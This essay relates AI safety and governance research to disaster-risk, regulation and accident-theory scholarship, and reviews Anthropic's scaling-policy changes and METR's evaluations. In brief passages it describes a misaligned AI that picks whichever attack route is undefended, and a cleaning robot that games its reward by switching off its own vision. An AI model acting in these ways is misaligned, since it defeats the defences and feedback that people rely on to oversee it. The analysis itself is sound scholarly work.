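*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of defence: preventing catastrophes, responding before they become global, and being resilient enough to survive those that do. Resilience is roughly the opposite of vulnerability.

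Cremer and Kemp acknowledge the 2018 papers but say the alternative frameworks had been little used and did not consider risks from the response. The second criticism is slightly unfair to Liu and colleagues, who briefly warn that attempts to reduce vulnerability may create new dangers. Researchers in the field had been using the disaster model for several years, so the charge of omission can apply to the field's most-cited texts but not to the field as a whole.

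The model has since spread. The introductory note to a 2024 anthology reprint of the paper by Liu and colleagues describes the paper's approach as "now widely adopted". The UN's disaster office has also taken up existential risk. According to the newsletter article *What could go wrong?*, the office surveyed experts on 302 hazards for a 2023 report and picked out ten that could escalate into global or existential catastrophe when combined with particular vulnerabilities and exposures.

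### Replies to the critique

When Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, much of the discussion was about funding, democracy and tone. Few commenters disputed the disaster model. One, writing as Rubi, thought the paper covered too much, asserted problems instead of arguing for them, and passed over obvious counterarguments. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The paper says it is unclear why this policy would work better than bans, but doesn't present its supporters' arguments for it.

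Cremer and Kemp replied that they had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, and had taken a clear position on only a few matters, including the need to learn from complex risk assessment in other fields. But Rubi's complaint is partly right even there. The volcano and the reflective particles show what the fuller model can add, but the discussion of risk models doesn't apply it to AI, the hazard whose high ranking Cremer and Kemp question most.

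Another commenter agreed that the line between direct and indirect risks is crude, and gave an example from AI. A single system might develop a superweapon, or an economy of automated systems might gradually stop serving human interests. The commenter often couldn't tell whether Cremer and Kemp disagreed with other researchers on substance or only on framing and emphasis, and suspected that disputes over the size of existential risk come mostly from different expectations about the future. If so, the disaster model can help people find where they disagree but can't settle those disagreements.

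### A hazard that may adapt

The model works well for dangers that AI creates through other systems. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but could also help a dictatorship find its opponents. It could also weaken nuclear deterrence by exposing a country's hidden weapons. The catastrophe would then be a nuclear war that AI had made more likely. Someone who studies AI and nuclear weapons as separate hazards could easily miss the connection.

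AI itself is harder to place in the model. Liu and colleagues define a hazard as an external source of danger, but they mention AI as a technology that creates hazards, list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, and list AI as a form of exposure. The same difficulty appears in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, which argues that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the global system.

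Disaster planners work on buildings and land use partly because they can't prevent earthquakes. Companies could decide not to build AI systems, so there is more reason to work on the hazard in AI than in earthquake planning. Cremer and Kemp themselves criticise Ord for recommending research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping development. A moratorium works by preventing the hazard, though one could also call it a way to reduce exposure.

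Adaptation is a more serious problem for the formula. Reinforcing a house doesn't change where the next earthquake strikes, but an AI system working against people might look for whatever people had left undefended. Suppose such a system could cause a disaster by any of five routes, such as the power grid or the banking system, and an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success on an undefended route and a 2 per cent chance on a defended one. The average chance across the five routes is the right figure for a hazard that strikes one at random, but it can understate the danger from a system that knows the defences and chooses the weakest.

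| Routes defended | Chance of disaster if the hazard strikes at random | Chance of disaster if it picks the weakest route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |

Every added defence helps against the random hazard, but the first four achieve nothing against the hazard that chooses its route. A sixth route that nobody had thought of would make the fifth defence useless too. Most real cases would fall between the two columns, because an AI system might know only some of the defences. Vulnerability to AI therefore depends on how capable the system is, so nobody can measure it once and for all, as an engineer might for a bridge.

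Liu and colleagues come close to this point when they describe the usual worry about superintelligence, that it would outmanoeuvre any human attempt to persuade, control or coerce it. They also concede that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few enormous hazards, which people can only manage directly. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable and the end of a simulated universe. A superintelligence that could get around every defence would be another such hazard. Cremer and Kemp criticise the focus on hazards, but it would be correct in that case.

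For less capable systems, some ways of reducing vulnerability work even if the attacker adapts. Emergency reserves that halve the damage from any successful attack would halve the expected loss in every row of the table, whichever route the system chose. One way to decide which reserves to build is to look, as Avin and colleagues do, for critical systems that several scenarios threaten. Using AI to guard the routes is less straightforward, because the guards would need access to the systems they protect. If the guards turned out to be unsafe, that access would give the hazard new routes of attack.

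## Regulation scholarship and the rules proposed for AI companies

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, so much depends on how carefully they work and who can make them more careful. Dafoe raised that question in 2018 when he compared controlling AI with getting profit-seeking firms to serve the public. By then, scholars of regulation had spent decades studying how inspectors tried to do this, with mixed success, in coal mines, nursing homes, slaughterhouses and banks.

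### Persuasion, plans and inspectors

Inspectors who punish every lapse lose the cooperation of managers who meant to comply, while those who only give advice encourage other managers to cheat. To avoid both problems, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The inspector starts with persuasion. If the firm resists, the inspector moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and can finally suspend or revoke its licence. If the firm begins to cooperate, the inspector moves back down. Most cases should end near the bottom because firms know that continued resistance can lead to the harshest penalties.

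The pyramid depends on inspectors detecting violations. Suppose a company saves $1 billion by skipping a safety test, and inspectors catch 1 in 20 companies that do so. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable, and few companies could pay it. The legal scholar John Coffee called this problem the deterrence trap in 1981. If inspectors caught half the violators, a fine of just over $2 billion would be enough. The pyramid also assumes that society can survive the first violation, because inspectors start with mild measures and learn from the response what kind of firm they are dealing with.

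Regulators must also decide what to demand. They can order a meat plant to install a particular oven, or they can limit the bacteria allowed in the finished product. They can also require the plant to work out where its process could go wrong, write a plan to prevent that, and keep records for an inspector. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named the last approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. It suits industries where firms differ too much for one prescribed technology and where regulators can't easily measure the result. Their cases came from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They warned that the approach involves regulators deeply in firms' affairs, partly because it is unclear what counts as "good management".

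The economist Lori Bennear measured the effect of such rules in 2007. Some American states required factories to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. Bennear found that reported toxic releases fell by roughly 30 per cent more at factories in these states than at comparable factories elsewhere, but the difference faded after about six years. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies were unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as society's main approach to protecting the environment.

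Under risk-based regulation, an agency gives most of its attention to the firms or activities that most threaten its goals. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of this approach to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers wanted to lighten the burden on industry. The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin identified five tasks for any agency that uses the approach: say who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and allocate resources by category. An agency that assesses the risk wrongly sends its inspectors to the wrong place. For example, Britain's financial regulator had put the bank Northern Rock on its longest review cycle, three years, before depositors queued to withdraw their money in 2007.

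Many agencies leave checking to private auditors, whom the audited firm often chooses and pays. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For about half the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

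The agency may also come to serve the industry it regulates, which scholars call capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example through licensing rules that keep out competitors. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, and the standing to act on it, so that someone outside the agency and the industry would notice if the two struck a bad bargain.

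All these approaches depend on somebody knowing what to regulate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to justify steering it. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people could correct cheaply later. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

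### Four AI proposals and their older relatives

Two of the best-known proposals for regulating advanced AI come from early AI governance research. Two others date from 2023 but involve several of the same people.

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets in 2019. A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones, and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of them, and the government would withdraw the licence of any private regulator whose clients missed the target. The proposal is close to third-party certification but adds competition, which gives private regulators a reason to invent better ways of overseeing AI.

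Regulatory markets share a problem with the old system in Gujarat, because companies would choose and pay the people who check them. Clark and Hadfield's safeguard is the government's power to punish bad results. This should work for drone crashes, which are common enough to count, but it would do little about a catastrophe that has never happened, since lax and strict regulators would both have perfect records until it happened. Hadfield had developed the idea of regulatory markets in a 2017 book about law and economics, *Rules for a Flat World*, before applying it to AI, so this is not a case of reinvention.

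In 2020, Brundage and 58 co-authors proposed ten mechanisms for checking what AI developers claim about their systems, including outside audits, rewards for finding flaws and a way to share incident reports. Audits are an old idea, and the report openly borrowed the rewards from computer security. Its technical mechanisms are more original. Tamper-resistant records and precise measurements of computing power could let an outsider verify a claim without seeing everything a company wants to keep secret, which a slaughterhouse inspector has much less need to do. The report also recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund AI audits, and the experiment in Gujarat is directly relevant to the question of funding.

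The fullest treatment of licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including Brundage and Hadfield. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting, and possibly a licence to deploy or even train them, and it cited licensing in industries such as aviation and medicine as precedents. Licensing would also give regulators the sanction at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, which is revoking a licence. Control may have to begin at an earlier stage for AI, because a model might be stolen, or cause harm inside the company, before anyone sells it, while a drug in a company's laboratory poses little danger to the public.

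Stigler would have looked first at who gains from a licence, and some of the paper's authors worked for leading AI companies. Capture can also weaken rules or prevent them. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how industry influences policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules, distorted priorities or no rules at all. They mentioned companies' power to set the agenda in 15 of the interviews.

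The AI company Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Such a policy lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire, like helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic loosely modelled its safeguard levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The safeguard levels resemble risk-based regulation, and the duty to assess risks and follow a plan resembles management-based regulation, except that no law required the plan and no inspector enforced it.

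The closest precedent for self-regulation by AI companies may be Responsible Care, a safety programme that the chemical industry adopted after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of the American programme were cutting pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. They blamed the lack of penalties, which let poor performers join and benefit from the programme's reputation.

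The original part of a scaling policy is its if-then form, a clever answer to Collingridge's dilemma. A company can agree to expensive safeguards early, while agreement is easy, and implement them only if the danger appears. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, describes this as an attempt to deal with risks that don't yet exist but could emerge quickly. The explanation cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, but no research on regulation. AI companies have made little use of regulatory studies. AI Frontiers' complaint that their risk practices seem to be evolving "in a vacuum" is fair in that respect, but too strong overall, since the companies did borrow from biosafety levels.

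### A plan without an inspector

The studies of factories and chemical companies suggest how a scaling policy might fail. A company will probably adopt the safeguards that are cheap or useful to it, and abandon those that would make it lose its place in the market. It will tend to settle doubtful cases in its own favour, perhaps sincerely. If the policy becomes inconvenient, the company can rewrite it.

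Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history, partly because the company reports its own lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists several from the first year on its page of policy updates. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the danger minimal, and it may have been right. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic made these judgments itself, whereas a meat plant that missed an inspection deadline would have to persuade somebody else with the same argument.

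Companies tended to adopt the safeguards they could afford. In May 2025, Anthropic activated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it described the costs as reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of the first one.

The most demanding promise was to stop developing or deploying models if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic thus faced both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide the evidence to persuade governments and competitors, but when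 its models came close, the evidence was still ambiguous and companies were already competing too hard to slow down easily.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. The old promise had always had an escape clause, and the second version of the policy broadened it to cover cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit the limits than to keep a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

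One change fits the prediction about doubtful cases particularly well. The old policy required a written case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one. This looks bad, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that the new model might sabotage its work, without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

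Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had happened. They add that under the new policy the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". Coglianese and Lazer would recognise this problem from their work on management-based regulation, which Williams and Freund don't mention. By the strict test, this is reinvention, but Williams and Freund were writing a blog post five years after the early field ended, and it was already common knowledge that companies judge themselves leniently.

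### The threshold in November 2026

The higher threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company crosses it when its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. The faster pace must also seem likely to continue. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its August 2026 risk report.

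METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the report. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on small choices about how to measure progress, which the policy leaves to Anthropic.

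On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This counts against a simple prediction that companies will judge in their own favour, but the declaration also had milder consequences than it would have had before. Under the old policy, such acceleration could have led to a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic plans to record its critical development work, search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and pursue its published safety goals. One of those goals was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company achieved this in October, almost three months early. The plan produced useful work even though nobody enforced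 it, much as in Bennear's factories.

Zinner found the declaration in an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus for investors, but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors in such documents, whereas a voluntary safety policy has no comparable penalty of its own.

According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws require developers of the most advanced AI to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Requiring such plans by law is management-based regulation in the full sense, and how well it works will depend on whether regulators can tell a good plan from a bad one.

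### Scholars of regulation turn to AI

After 2021, the two literatures began to overlap. Veale, Matus and Gorwa (2023), in *AI and Global Governance*, reviewed research on AI together with older work on computing and on regulation in general. They covered ethics councils, industry standards, contracts, treaties and national laws with effects abroad, and urged researchers to ask who benefits from them. An author who starts with that question will notice regulatory capture early, which an author who starts with a technology's dangers may not.

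Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, drew directly on the older work. In one paper, he applied the "three lines of defence", a model from corporate risk management, to AI companies. In this model, managers handle risks first, specialists check the managers, and independent auditors check both. Fry describes the Australian financial regulator using the same model for banks and insurers.

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues addressed an old dispute about how specific rules should be. A principle might say that AI systems must be safe, while a rule might prescribe a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce but can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave companies room to interpret them. They recommended starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as people learn which safety practices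 work. The supervision is essential to their argument, because without it a company could interpret a vague principle for itself, roughly as Anthropic could under the scaling policies. They also assumed that AI developers were best placed to invent safety practices, an assumption familiar from management-based regulation.

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum argued that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for fixed rules to work well. They compared management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner stays close enough to pull it back. The comparison helps explain this approach's flexibility, but it assumes that the owner can see the dog and is strong enough to hold it.

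Fry raises a different objection, drawing on Black's work to argue that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of measurable risk. An agency can't sort such systems into reliable categories, so it has no basis for giving some less attention than others.

### Amodei's five principles

The most prominent call for enforcement in 2026 came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company with a scaling policy. He called in September for AI companies to slow down, and in November he outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He argued that one company that broke ranks could endanger everyone.

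Most of Amodei's principles resemble older forms of regulation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents, much as in management-based regulation. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a dangerous model even before its release, a power similar to those at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had credited this idea to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

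The other two principles would limit speed directly, one by restricting the use of AI to improve AI and the other by controlling how fast the whole industry advances. Under the first, a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors. American merger law similarly requires companies planning a large merger to wait while officials examine it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates, with high uncertainty, that the AI waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Lifland expects would add about two weeks if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer, and he also wants an international agreement.

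Amodei says his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow. Stigler's theory gives a good reason to be suspicious, because established companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than newcomers.

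Some details don't fit that theory. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite of both. The threshold for government intervention deserves closer attention. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft of Anthropic's legislative proposals would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators might choose the same figures, but they should have advice from someone other than the regulated company.

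Embedded evaluators would help with the problem in the deterrence example, since they could make violations much easier to detect. But they could also grow too close to the company, which is why the US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors between power stations. It also matters who controls what the evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave public-interest groups without the information that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted them to have. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore need to give someone other than the company the final decision on redactions.

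## Accident theory and the early account of AI accidents

Evaluators who work inside an AI company need some idea of how disasters happen to know what to look for. By 2004, safety scientists had several theories about this, mostly from studying reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. They disagreed about whether anyone can prevent accidents in very complex systems, but they agreed that a broken part or a careless operator is rarely a sufficient explanation.

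### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, 2019). *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties he thought responsible. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly see or understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly affects the others, leaving no slack to correct a mistake. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are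 frequent.

Perrow thought backups, the obvious remedy, could make things worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

A backup can improve reliability less than expected because the software that manages it can also fail. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 1,000 flights, and an engineer adds a second one. If the two fail independently, both will fail on the same flight only once in a million. But if the software that decides which computer to trust fails once in 10,000 flights, the whole system will fail about once in 10,000 too. This is ten times better than a single computer, but a hundred times worse than the engineer expected. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions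 of its control system. Every software problem that appeared in its flight tests came from the software managing the redundancy.

Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious. Researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful. According to Vanderbilt University, one of them, Karlene Roberts, got her early ideas on Navy ships, where crews did risky technical work with few errors. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a recollection that the researchers were interested in groups for which "the first error was the last trial". They had been publishing on this problem since the late 1980s, before Bostrom raised it about existential risk in 2002.

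Researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and found four traits in what they called high-reliability organisations. Everyone in these organisations agrees that safety matters as much as performance. A shared culture lets people use their own judgment within central rules. The organisations also learn from accidents and near misses, and they have plenty of redundancy.

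Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far apart, so they have time to correct mistakes. A carrier crew in peacetime can postpone a landing. These systems are loosely coupled, and the researchers who studied them reported that the staff knew almost everything technical about their work. By contrast, at any time NASA's Space Shuttle had over 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. An AI company is more like NASA than like a carrier in peacetime, because its developers don't fully understand their models and safety is not their only goal.

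Dulac and colleagues also object to Perrow's pessimism because redundancy is only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, loosen the coupling, or design plugs that fit only the right socket. They can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

### An accident with no broken part

Leveson's own approach, system safety, treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers identify the states a system must never enter, turn these into constraints, and assign a person or component to enforce each one. An accident happens when that control fails, and it can fail even if every part meets its specification. Leveson (2011) gives the example of an Airbus that landed at Warsaw on a wet runway. Its software was meant to block the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, whenever the plane was in the air. Because the wheels were skimming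 over water, the software treated the plane as still flying and blocked the reversers.

Roel Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four things that a controller, whether a person, a machine or an organisation, needs in this account. They help to explain the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart labelled R. He typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was navigating, but there R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains.

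- A goal, including safety constraints: the crew had to keep the plane clear of the mountains, and they knew it.
- A means of acting: the crew could steer, and the computer carried out the instruction it received.
- Feedback: the computer did not warn the pilot that the first R on its list was not the nearest one, and the crew did not check where the turn was taking them.
- An accurate model: the pilot believed that R meant Rozo, as it did on his chart.

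So the crew had the right goal and the means to achieve it, but the pilot acted on a false belief and got too little feedback to correct it. "Pilot error" is a true description, but Leveson gives seven explanations that fit the same facts, and several trace the accident to people who were not on the plane. The airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate beacon names. The company that supplied the charts and the navigation data had not told airlines that the two differed. No worldwide standard governed navigation databases.

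The point at which an investigator stops looking for causes affects what people do to prevent the next accident. Retraining the crew's colleagues would protect only their airline, but a common standard for beacon names would protect every airline. An investigator looking for a faulty component would have found none, because the chart and the computer both worked as designed. A drawback of Leveson's method is that it produces a long list of contributing factors, and somebody still has to decide which to fix first.

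### The cleaning robot

The best-known early account of AI accidents is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about technical research, not governance. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems, and sets out five research problems, using an office cleaning robot as its example. The last column of the table below restates each problem in Leveson's terms.

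| Problem | What the robot might do | What is wrong with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase to finish faster | The goal leaves out a constraint |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess | The robot can falsify its own feedback |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone | People can't afford to give feedback often |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The robot acts before it has a good model |
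| Distributional shift | Clean a factory as if it were an office | The model no longer fits the surroundings |

Amodei and colleagues wrote that a badly chosen objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Leveson had likewise argued that software can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause a disaster. Yet Amodei and colleagues cite nothing by Perrow, Leveson or the high-reliability researchers among their 170 references. They note that this kind of accident arises in "almost any engineering discipline", but the source they cite for this is a blog post by co-author Jacob Steinhardt.

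"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites econometrics, Charles Goodhart on monetary policy, and a video of someone exploiting a bug in a Super Mario game, so the omission wasn't the result of reading only machine learning papers. By the strict test, the paper reinvented Leveson's point about specifications, though it did say that other engineers face the problem. It also added to her point by proposing, among other things, to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings more than a passive robot would have. It explained that even this could go wrong, because a robot carrying a heavy box would be dangerous if it suddenly did nothing.

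The charge does not hold for another branch of engineering, mathematical verification. Amodei and colleagues praised its use on the American aircraft collision avoidance system but explained that such verification is often impossible for modern machine learning, so under the test they rejected it with a reason.

The table's last column covers only the robot and the feedback it gets. It leaves out the company that sold the robot, the manager who set its schedule and the agency that inspects the building. That omission is acceptable in a list of technical problems, but it became a weakness when policy researchers adopted "accident" as one of their two main categories of risk.

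### Three accounts of one crash

By 2019, many writers on AI policy divided its risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this leaves out much of the danger, because both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. They proposed a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people act. Their historical example was the European railways of 1914, which worked as intended and were not misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped start the First World War.

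Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discussed a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned emergency braking off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project.

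*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), in circulation since 2020, used the same crash to test the categories of Amodei and colleagues. The safety driver was looking at a phone, which at first suggests a supervision problem, but Uber's managers could check on their drivers afterwards and rarely did. Federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". *Unsafe at any AUC* adds that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and uses the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they could hardly control.

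The three accounts complement each other. Pressure from competitors and from inside the company explains why the brakes were off, and lax management explains why nobody corrected the driver. Each account suggests a remedy other than a better vision system.

Raji and Dobbe found a similar pattern in the fatal crash of a Tesla in Florida in 2016. The driver could have overridden the Autopilot at any time, so the car met a standard that AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility. But he didn't intervene, and investigators found that Tesla's design had contributed to his overreliance on the automation. Raji and Dobbe chose only a few cases, all of which matched the categories, so they can't show how often organisations are at fault. The crash does show that people may not override a system even when they can.

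The structural argument closely resembles older work. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote in 1997 that ordinary people under pressure to be "more productive and less costly" prepare the way for an accident. If one trigger doesn't cause it, another probably will. Leveson applied this to Bhopal, where the plant's owners had cut staff, postponed maintenance and switched off the refrigeration. A worker's mistake triggered the disaster, but a similar leak had happened the year before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche.

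That is nearly Rasmussen's argument under a new name, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article mentions no accident theorist. By the test, it looks like reinvention. But the omission is weaker evidence than a gap in a reference list would be, because online articles often cite sources only through links. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also present structure as a standard idea in social science, not as their discovery. They asked for social scientists and historians to join the field, which would have included Perrow, but they didn't mention safety engineers.

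Zwetsloot and Dafoe extended the idea to relations between countries. An international standard can settle the name of a radio beacon, but no authority above rival governments can stop them all from deploying unsafe weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore thought safety was a political problem as well as a technical one.

### Maas borrows from Perrow

At least one early researcher drew directly on Perrow's accident theory. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, applied his two properties to AI. Many AI systems are opaque even to their developers, which makes them interactively complex. Many, such as high-frequency trading systems, also act on each other faster than people can intervene, which makes them tightly coupled. Competition worsens both problems because it rewards speed and discourages companies from sharing what they learn from errors.

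Maas used the theory to question some popular safeguards. Bostrom had suggested automatic tripwires that would shut down an AI system if it behaved dangerously. Maas pointed out that tripwires are added parts that can fail or react unexpectedly, like the zirconium in the Fermi reactor. A human supervisor may not help either. In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews trusted their Patriot missile system when it wrongly identified friendly aircraft as hostile, and shot the aircraft down. It is also unclear what a near miss would look like in an opaque system, so operators might get few warnings.

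He also identified cases where the theory applies less well. A biased algorithm that advises judges can do serious harm, but courts are slow enough for somebody to notice the pattern. For riskier uses, he recommended loosening the coupling, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, sharing incident reports, and using varied AI designs so that they don't all fail together.

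Maas cites Perrow, Scott Sagan's study of accidents with nuclear weapons, Bostrom, and Amodei and colleagues. He does not cite Leveson or the high-reliability researchers, who were Perrow's main critics. This may be why he treats accidents as inevitable, although he recommends loosening the coupling, as Dulac and colleagues also do. Others in AI policy knew Perrow's work too. GeekWire reported that speakers at a 2019 workshop put *Normal Accidents* on a short reading list.

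### The complaint from safety engineers

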